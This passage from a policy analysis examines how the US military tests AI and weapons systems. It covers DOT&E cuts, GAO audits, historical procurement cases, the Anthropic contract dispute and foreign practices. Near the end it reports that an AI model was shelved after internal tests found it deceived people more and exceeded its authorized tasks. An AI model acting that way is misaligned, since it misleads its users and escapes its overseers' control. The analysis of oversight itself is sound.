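Defenders of the administration's approach argue that delay also kills people. American forces already face attacks by cheap drones, and their enemies change tactics without waiting for test results. In October 2026, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued corrected guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

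This argument can be strong. In a hypothetical case, enemy drones are killing 20 soldiers a month, and a new defensive system would halve the losses. Delaying it for six months of extra tests would lead to 60 more deaths. If the tests had a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 friendly troops, they would save 10 lives on average, so a commander who waited for them would be making a serious mistake.

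However, the same figures support a short test. If two weeks of testing would find eight out of ten such faults, it would save 8 lives on average, while the delay would lead to about 5 deaths. The argument from delay is also much weaker in peacetime, when six months of testing would lead to deaths only if a war started before it ended. It is therefore a good argument for fast procedures in a war, but not for applying wartime standards to every AI project.

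Defenders also say that the old procedures were slow without being better. Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept advanced technology from the troops. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology. Wood and Hamilton, who oppose simply cutting reviews, agree that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than developing its next version. A year of careful testing gives a commander little protection if the developer has replaced the tested version by the time the testing ends.

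Third, defenders can point out that the president kept the duty to test. The memorandum calls for "rigorous" measures that include TEVV, and neither it nor the January memo repeals the testing statutes. The Pentagon can also argue that people remain responsible for what its systems do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But responsibility is a poor substitute for testing, because a commander can be accountable for an agent and still have no way of knowing that it confuses ambulances with armored vehicles. The same statement describes a human operator as always "in the loop", although the directive allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further operator input.

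### The critics' case

In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned of friendly fire and lost bases and objected to the 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive. He doubted that the Pentagon could analyze in that time how each change would affect the risks to American troops (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the Pentagon would reduce the resulting dangers if a revision sped up fielding, compressed TEVV or left commanders less room for judgment.

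In terms of the two-country game, Gallego thinks more of the harm from an unreliable weapon falls on its owner than the Pentagon assumes. If an accident deprives the United States of an airbase it needs to fight a war, cutting tests could leave the country weaker than fielding the weapon a year later would have. Accidents that an enemy provokes would add to that harm.

Answers to the letter's questions would help test this claim. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to drive American forces out of allied countries, and whether allies are briefed on such weapons in or passing through their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization, has staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous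 weapons policy* (2026) reports that the answers were due by June 26. Gallego's letter includes no estimate of how often accidents would happen or how many lives would be lost because of slower fielding, so he identifies a plausible danger without showing that it outweighs the harm from delay.

Critics in civil society distrust the memorandum's assurances more generally. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That criticism mostly concerns surveillance and data, but the same doubt applies to the testing provisions, since agencies could meet the deadlines for faster adoption while neglecting their assurance duties.

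Wood and Hamilton warn that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some deadly, and that cutting red tape won't make machine-learning systems easier to test. To reduce the conflict between speed and evidence, they would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, where they could advise engineers who are still designing a system. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end, when a defect may force engineers to redo every version built on top of it.

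If this shortened the delay enough, it would change the payoffs in the game. If testing took a month instead of a year, going first might be worth 1 point instead of 6, and a country that cut tests would lose more from accidents than it gained from going first. But the advisers would help only companies that wanted advice, so they would have little effect on careless ones. An adviser who helped design a weapon might also be reluctant to find fault with it later, so the final reviewers would still need to be independent.

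### Proposals in Congress

The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so Congress could protect a safeguard by writing it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would do this for the senior review of autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the draft would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

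The words "human responsibility" would not by themselves require much testing, since the Pentagon could say a commander is responsible for an agent simply because she ordered its use. The draft's testing criteria would probably lead to more testing, because they would give officials something specific to check.

The House bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that influences decisions about force. These could cover planning agents that the Senate bill's weapons provisions might miss. By October 15, 2026, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a text, so neither bill was law.

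Congress has not consistently supported stricter tests. In December 2025 it created the alternative pathway under which DOT&E can no longer block a test plan. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that year's defense act set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The committee's policy might improve testing, but the Pentagon could waive or rewrite it more easily than a statute.

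Congress will soon face another choice between speed and control. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and field large numbers of drones quickly, and wants it to reach an initial operating capability by October 2027. A November 30 memo set an end-of-December deadline for consulting Congress about giving the command its own buying authority. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress can refuse to grant new authority, but it would have to pass a new restriction to stop the Pentagon from moving quickly under its existing authority.

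### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also act as a brake by refusing to let the military use its model for certain tasks. Anthropic did this in the contract dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil, in effect judging its products unfit for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these limits on February 27, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

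That conclusion goes further than the dispute supports. A government can reasonably object when a private company decides which lawful operations its armed forces may carry out, especially if the company could withdraw its software during a war. The January memo had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A government could insist on making the final decision about how its forces use AI and still test the software carefully before deciding.

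But a supplier's refusal contains information as well as a demand. If a manufacturer warned that a missile's fuse failed in extreme cold, the army would be foolish to ignore the warning just because the manufacturer has no right to choose the missile's targets. An AI company has seen its model fail in ways that the military's testers may not have discovered. The Pentagon could reject the company's veto but require an independent test of the use that worried it, so that removing the veto doesn't also remove a check.

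Competition among suppliers weakens that check further. Seven other companies have agreements to supply AI for classified networks, so a company that refuses may lose the contract without preventing the use it objects to. The companies are also in a race, since each might prefer that none of them accept a dangerous job but expects a competitor to take it.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

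## Whether independent testing changes what is fielded

Anthropic could keep its model out of some military uses by refusing to sell it on the Pentagon's terms, but a tester who distrusts a weapon can only report what she found. Other people decide whether to buy or use the weapon, and they often have strong reasons to want it. If they usually go ahead despite bad results, the military will learn from testing how an agent fails, but testing won't do much to keep the agent out of use. The American record includes one weapon that was cancelled partly because of its tests and many that were kept despite bad results.

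### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an armored vehicle with twin 40-millimeter guns aimed by radar and computer. It was supposed to protect Army divisions from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army planned to buy more than 600 and, to save time, began production before it had finished testing.

GAO, the congressional auditor, testified in 1984 that a check begun in November 1981 showed the contractor had not fixed faults in the Sergeant York air defense gun from the original competition. A seven-month reliability test did not run as planned because the prototypes were not in good enough condition for Army testers to evaluate. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), GAO urged the Army to confirm the gun's reliability before buying more, but the Army kept buying it. GAO also reported in *Army's Acquisition of the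 Division Air Defense Gun* (1984) that Army data sheets on the test results left out some information.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then ordered $54 million of tests under battlefield conditions, and the newly created DOT&E monitored them. Congress continued the program but would release the money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded its contract specifications, according to Time. After the tests, DOT&E's first director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective" at its main job. Weinberger canceled it on August 27, 1985. The Pentagon had already spent $1.8 billion and paid for 65 guns.

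This is the best American evidence that an independent test can stop a weapon, although work on the same gun had continued for almost four years despite unfavorable findings. Before 1985, officials could keep the program going by doing nothing, but Congress's condition meant that Weinberger could continue it only by signing a statement that the tests contradicted.

The Army also had other air defense weapons. In The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), Weinberger says the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over them and that canceling it would save $3 billion. He might have decided differently if the Army had had nothing else to shoot down helicopters with. Afterwards, GAO recommended that on future accelerated programs the Army determine whether a weapon works before approving initial production. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented because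 the program no longer existed.

### The F-35's late production decision

The Pentagon followed a testing requirement for the F-35, the stealth fighter flown by the United States and many allies, but kept buying the jet before testing was finished. It had planned to approve full-rate production in 2019, but by law it first needed the results of operational testing. That testing included mock battles in a Navy simulator because no test range could reproduce enough modern air defenses. The simulator was years late. Pilots finished the 64 required trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

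Officials waited to meet the testing requirement rather than ask Congress for an exemption. But by the time the formal approval came, Lockheed Martin had delivered about 1,000 F-35s, including more than 140 in each of 2021 and 2022, and the Marine Corps had been using its F-35s in combat since 2018. The requirement delayed the approval by more than four years but had little effect on how many aircraft the services received or whether they flew them in war.

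The requirement may still have improved the testing. Without it, the Pentagon might have given up on an expensive, overdue simulator and relied on flights against weaker defenses. But the case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the production decision will restrain AI agents, because "low-rate" production turned out to include 1,000 fighters, and software is much easier to copy than aircraft.

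### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Patriot was a mature system that the Army had tested for decades, so the shootdowns seem at first to have come from a fault that testing missed.

The Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war were, to some extent, too rare a failure for testing to reveal. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in areas covered by about 60 Patriot units, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If a battery made a fatal mistake once in a million encounters, the coalition could expect several shootdowns, but no affordable series of trials would have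 revealed the fault.

But the weakness behind the mistakes was well known. Patriot crews relied partly on an electronic system in which aircraft answer a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The board noted that this system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, yet the military hadn't fixed the problem.

Crews also ran Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software, which made things worse. This would make sense under a heavy missile attack that left no time to think, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A British inquiry found that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar, because the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad.

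Testers might find and record that an agent sometimes confuses two units with similar names. That finding protects nobody unless engineers fix the fault or officers learn to check the names, and someone needs the authority and money to make sure one of these happens.

### Armored trucks rushed to Iraq

Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. In 2007 roadside bombs were killing more American troops in Iraq than any other weapon, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The military ordered thousands while tests were still under way. By July 2009 it had sent more than 13,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan.

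GAO reviewed the program in 2009 and judged this fast approach a success. The manufacturers used proven technology, and because several of them competed, the military could drop designs that did badly. Testers also ran the most important test early, setting off explosives under sample vehicles to find out whether the people inside would have survived. They left reliability, handling and maintenance for later, and mechanics had to modify many vehicles already in the war.

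The haste was reasonable because the danger of waiting was large and measurable, and because a short test covered the most important fault. But the benefits were probably smaller than Gates believed. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with moderately armored ones saved lives, but that buying MRAPs brought no clear further reduction in deaths.

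The case for fielding counter-drone agents quickly can be similar. The pattern fits the headquarters agent less well. Nobody can name the one fault that matters most in a planner, so no short test of it is comparable to setting off an explosion under a truck. An army could still use part of the method by buying several agents, testing them for the worst mistakes it can think of, and dropping any that make those mistakes.

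### How often testers say no

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember a canceled gun better than a flawed weapon that entered service. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a broader picture. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and master plans and rejected one. It approved 87 plans for individual tests and rejected one. In both rejections, the program lacked the resources to check the computer models that its tests depended on.

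A low rejection rate doesn't prove the approval requirement is weak. Program managers know what DOT&E expects and may fix a bad plan before submitting it. DOT&E also often approves a plan with conditions, such as testing every capability the system is supposed to have.

The test results themselves were much less favorable than the approvals.

| Judgment | Systems judged in fiscal 2025 | Fully met the standard | Share in the nine years before |
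|---|---|---|---|
| Effective in its intended missions | 11 | 4 | 53 percent |
| Suitable (reliable, safe, usable by its crews) | 13 | 3 | 48 percent |
| Survivable against enemy attack | 12 | 6 | 30 percent |

The fiscal 2025 sample is too small to show that weapons are getting worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53 percent, DOT&E would find four or fewer effective systems in a group of 11 about one time in five. The nine earlier years provide a larger sample, in which DOT&E judged 167 systems for effectiveness and found that 78 fell short at least partly. The Pentagon has not abandoned dozens of weapons, as it would have if a bad verdict normally stopped one.

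That isn't necessarily a failure of testing. A verdict of "partially effective" may mean that a radar works against most targets, and its users would rather have it than nothing. They can fix the fault, plan around it or avoid using the radar in conditions where it fails. In the American system, testing mostly changes how the military repairs and uses weapons. This works best when the faults are specific and stable. A crew can remember that a radar works poorly in heavy rain, but would have more trouble acting on a warning that an agent sometimes gives bad advice for reasons nobody has identified.

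In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, DOT&E also couldn't assess at least one of the three qualities because early tests or early use had produced too little data. It rated the testing as fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. It marked down some of the other 10 because a service had fielded the system before operational testing, or because the tested version did not match the fielded one. Both reasons would apply directly to agents.

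### What happened to the test office in 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff to 30. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions, not all of them filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 106 filled positions, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 82 civilians and 12 service members. Even by the lower count, the order cut more than half of the civilian staff.

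DOT&E later regained some positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit released that June, gives the authorized numbers for each part of the office, including these:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
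| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment regained almost all its positions, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its former ones. Land warfare would probably handle an AI agent for an Army headquarters. According to Military Times, DOT&E also abolished the directorate that dealt with policy and emerging technologies. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI still needs a chapter on generative AI, and it is unclear who in the smaller office has the time and knowledge to write it.

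The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Some of the drop was routine. GAO reports that some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled others, and some entries had been merged. In other cases, DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee the program. The audit doesn't show how many of those decisions officials would have made with a full staff.

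Each person has more to do, even with the shorter list. DOT&E had about two programs for each authorized civilian position before the cuts. That rose to almost six in June 2025, then fell to nearly four after the partial recovery. The "action officers", who follow individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in fields they didn't know well, or both. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, which cut the officers off from test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database.

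The gap is widest on the middle tier of acquisition, the fast pathway for prototypes and rapid fielding that skips some traditional steps. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. DOT&E's criteria for choosing programs include high congressional interest and critical combat capability, so a prominent agent program such as Agent Network would have a better chance of independent oversight than an obscure one.

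GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so. The action officers who described the risk also had an interest in defending their office. Still, it is only weakly reassuring that no failure has been confirmed after one year, because weapons take years to reach the field and a smaller test office would discover fewer of the failures that resulted from its reduced oversight.

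### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. Hegseth believed these functions slowed the delivery of good weapons to the troops, and he expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech reported by Military Times, he gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more purchases that go wrong if troops got useful weapons sooner.

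The services run their own operational tests, so a large office that supervises them could duplicate some of their work. According to GAO, the reorganization streamlined some processes. DOT&E still published 43 reports in fiscal 2025, and its acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote in the annual report that the office had kept its objectivity and independence.

But the argument holds only if oversight was a main cause of delay, and GAO's earlier work suggests it wasn't. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Program officials promise too much, tests reveal the problem, and the officials then blame the tests for the delay. Major programs were taking about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Removing testers from such a program would field its weapons sooner, but with the same faults.

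The Pentagon has also been slow to explain the reorganization. Congress ordered DOT&E to report on its effects within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, and in May the report was overdue. In August, members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth for the studies behind the cuts and the savings estimate. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they also objected that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Losing public access to these reports could matter as much as the staff cuts, because the reports can't forbid anything and depend on readers in Congress and the press to act on them, as the Sergeant York's critics did.

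The cuts weaken the testing requirements without repealing them. Even when the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a test, an office with too few experts can approve a poor test plan because nobody notices what it leaves out.

### Policies that lag behind good practice

Restoring DOT&E's staff would not by itself give the Pentagon good tests for agents. In the December 2025 report, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of companies that develop complicated products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles, regularly gather user feedback, and use "digital twins", detailed computer models that they update as the product changes. The Pentagon's policies for major programs and the middle tier mostly did not include these practices. GAO also examined eight weapon programs and found no evidence that any had fully implemented them.

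The policies for the software pathway, which an agent program would probably use, came closer. But a program can test in short cycles and still measure the wrong thing.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The members of Congress who signed the August letter said the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of the 13 by then. Hegseth had ordered less test oversight and better test facilities in his November 2025 overhaul of weapons buying. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not judge whether the overhaul would help.

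### Guidance that nobody has to enforce

The Pentagon also has policies called Responsible AI, which are meant to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. They are based on six "tenets" from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how well the department carries them out. GAO surveyed ten military organizations about one AI project each, including projects on target recognition and agentic AI.

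All ten organizations had taken at least one step toward governing their projects. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Four had not identified operational risks. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. The organizations answered in the summer of 2025, and GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department.

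When a requirement is missing, testers have nothing written to check the system against, though the project may still be safe because its engineers may test it carefully for other reasons. One Air Force respondent also said that suppliers did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms (Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes from the responses). That obstacle would affect almost any agent built on a commercial model.

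The division in charge of the guidance had also filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials doubted that it would fill the rest during a restructuring, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, and EconoTimes. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

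Officials knew of 378 AI projects across the department in February 2026 and thought the actual number was higher. A three-person division could hardly track them all, let alone find the few agents on GenAI.mil that need a formal review.

A fully staffed division might not act as a brake either. The guidance assigns most of the work to the organizations that want the AI, and it was originally meant partly to speed adoption by building trust. Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI should also use models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military applications. An office with that mission might give developers useful advice but has no obvious reason to block a popular agent.

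### What DOT&E reports about AI

Quade's introduction to the annual report lists AI with hypersonic weapons, lasers and quantum devices as technologies that testers must keep up with. He wants test ranges that can imitate enemies who use AI. He also wants testers to measure how much work, fatigue and frustration AI-heavy systems cause their operators, often through surveys. During the year, DOT&E completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

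These aims are sensible, and the survey work is relevant to whether officers can keep supervising an agent through a long shift. But a survey can't show whether they catch the agent's mistakes.

DOT&E's annual report has separate entries for dozens of programs, from torpedoes to an Army payroll system, but none for Maven Smart System. Maven may still have been tested, since the services have their own testers and DOT&E does not give every system it oversees a separate entry. But Congress had no comparable public, independent assessment of the military's most important AI planning tool.

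### A company that held back its own model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model in late September after internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's alignment standards. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

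This decision is a clearer example of a test stopping an AI system than anything in the public military record, though no outside tester forced it. The test was binding because a model reaches customers only if OpenAI decides to release it, so the people who saw the bad result could act on it before anyone depended on the model. If a test office criticized Maven today, a general who acted on the criticism would have to take the system away from users who like it.

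Waiting was also fairly easy for OpenAI, which could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Weinberger was in a somewhat similar position in 1985, since the Army still had its older air defense weapons. A commander who is losing a war and has no other planning agent would find a bad test result much harder to accept.

Financial incentives may have had the same effect. OpenAI could quickly lose customers if a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, while a military program manager may have changed jobs before a fault appears. OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so its caution apparently extended beyond a single decision.

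The weakness of the company's control is that the same leaders set the standard, judge the result and gain from a release. If they had lowered the standard in September, the public might never have known. By contrast, DOT&E's director doesn't answer to the programs the office judges, but on the alternative pathway the office can only comment on their plans.

The Army could combine the two arrangements for its headquarters agent by keeping the approved model running and blocking each new one from the network until testers outside the program had signed a favorable report. If a new model failed, the staff would use the slightly older one for a few more weeks, and a colonel who wanted the new one would have to persuade a named official to overrule the testers in writing. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models works against this arrangement, because every failed test would mean missing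 the deadline.

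## Whether rivalry lowers standards in other militaries

The United States was not under invasion when Hegseth set his 30-day target. If competition between militaries lowers standards, armies that lose people and territory every week should test even less than the Pentagon does, and armies in safer countries should test more. Ukraine, Russia, Israel, China and Britain offer a rough check on this prediction. The evidence is uneven, because Ukraine publishes its approval procedures while Russia and China keep most of theirs secret.

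### Ukraine's ten-day approvals

Before 2022, a new Ukrainian weapon went through factory tests, state trials and a review by a high-level commission. This usually took one to two years, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*. Since the Russian invasion, a new weapon has needed only the last step of the old process, an approval for use in combat. These approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials expect every weapon to go through the full process once the fighting ends.

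The government then shortened the remaining step, to 20 days in November 2023 and 10 days in May 2024. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Only five documents* that a manufacturer submits five documents, including its test methods and a report confirming each characteristic it claims for the weapon. The manufacturer can run the tests itself. CSIS found that approval could take up to three months in practice, though drones were often approved within two weeks. The General Staff's directorate for unmanned systems carried out the necessary tests for drones.

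On March 2, 2026, the government relaxed the rules again. Manufacturers now write and approve their own technical specifications. The military can buy small drones and jamming equipment with a manufacturer's certificate in place of the usual state quality checks, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. This weakens verification, because the company chooses what it will be checked against. For example, a drone with a specified range of 10 kilometers would pass if it flew that far, even if most brigades needed 20.

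The ministry reports in *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026) that it approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day. That was 55 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

Much of the evaluation now happens at the front. Ukraine's defense ministry spends most of its drone money on models already proven in combat, according to *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement*, published by the country's anti-corruption agency (NACP). One front-line unit ordered a batch of AI guidance modules, which steer a drone over its last 400 to 500 meters, after a single demonstration. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, says the first 10 launches all hit their targets. If the module's true success rate were below 74 percent, the chance of 10 hits in 10 launches would be less than 5 percent, so the unit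 learned a good deal from a small trial.

Waiting would also have meant fewer successful strikes. CSIS reports that AI navigation and targeting software raised the success rate of cheap attack drones from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent. A brigade that launches 100 drones a week could therefore score up to 50 fewer hits for every week it delays the software for further tests.

Ukraine still runs formal tests. In September 2026, the defense ministry ran what it calls its first large-scale test of AI guidance under a single scenario, described in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometers, find a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven companies did.

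Three attempts don't reliably separate good modules from mediocre ones. A module that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one that hits only 30 percent of the time still has about a 22 percent chance. The test also came after AI guidance was already in combat use, when successful strikes with it had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Officials were mainly choosing which products to buy in bulk.

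Both the combat record and this test measure hits. The ministry mentions no civilian cars or decoys near the target in its description of the test, so a module that locks onto the wrong vehicle one time in ten might have passed easily. At the front, a drone strike that destroys a farmer's truck may be recorded as a success if nobody inspects the wreck. The ministry responds that a person still selects the target and decides to attack, which leaves the module with a fairly narrow task.

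There may have been exceptions. A Ukrainian drone developer says that in mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their radio links and attacked whatever they found, without human approval. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died (*Line Crossed?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026) and officially fields no such weapons.

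Ukraine's experience applies only partly to open-ended agents. A guidance module does one thing, and its operator usually sees within seconds whether it worked, but a headquarters agent gives no such quick feedback.

### What wreckage reveals about Russian testing

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is the strongest known case of a military fielding an autonomous weapon despite the harm it does. Ukrainian technicians found modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025, but none in those intercepted in October and November. Without a modem, no operator could have chosen the target or called off the attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat and kept developing it even though it was causing civilian casualties. In one reported incident in May 2025, seven V2Us detected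 a crowd of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled the crowd and attacked.

This evidence comes largely from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and accounts differ. Euromaidan Press's *GUR* (the initials of Ukraine's military intelligence service) calls the V2U drone semi-autonomous. Investigators also can't tell from wreckage which tests the drone went through. Russian engineers may never have tested it near a crowd, or they may have known how it would behave there and fielded it anyway.

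Other Russian drones were developed much as Ukraine's were. Volunteers built the first Molniya attack drones in garages, and the state paid for mass production only after the design had worked in battle. Developers of the Tyuvik, which homes in on a target chosen by its operator, first tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In Ukraine, an AI drone that intercepts Russian attack drones took a similar time, less than a year, to go from prototype to successful combat use, according to Euromaidan Press's *One click from operator* (2026).

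Price probably affects how much either side tests. An early Molniya cost about $300, while the more sophisticated Lancet costs about $50,000. An army can find out whether a $300 drone works by launching a hundred of them at the enemy, which costs less than almost any test program if the harm to people hit by mistake is not counted.

Russia plans a national certification system for drones and AI-enabled autonomous systems that would cover both military and civilian requirements. But the country's draft AI law exempts defense, and the ten-year armament program that sets which weapons it will build is secret, as Bondar notes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether certification will restrain military AI or only standardize drone parts.

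### Israel's sample check

Israel's Lavender system shows that an army can test an AI system, find it reasonably accurate and still use it in a way that puts many civilians at risk. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews about Lavender with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had flagged up to 37,000 people.

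According to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war. The staff judged 90 percent correct, and the army then authorized wide use of the lists. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The check was statistically sound. If the sample contained 300 names and 270 were right, the true accuracy was probably between 86 and 93 percent. The problem was how the army used that figure. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked, though being marked did not always lead to a strike. The sample also measured only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not how many relatives and neighbors would die if the army bombed his home.

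The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about what "identify" means, since a database that ranks people by suspicion could fit both accounts.

Reporting since then has revealed more about Israel's use of AI but hasn't settled the dispute. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the military's use of commercial AI models had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It also included an intelligence officer's account of catching an error in which a list of names in several people's files turned out to be a list of students taking an exam. The 90 percent figure still rests on anonymous sources, and the military does not appear to have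 published the check behind it.

### Caution and haste in China

Chinese officials have called for caution for years. In a December 2021 position paper for the UN, China said that weapons should always remain under human control and that people should be able to halt them at any time. But its definitions are much less restrictive. A 2022 Chinese working paper reserved the label "unacceptable" for weapons with a set of extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would leave nearly all other weapons unrestricted.

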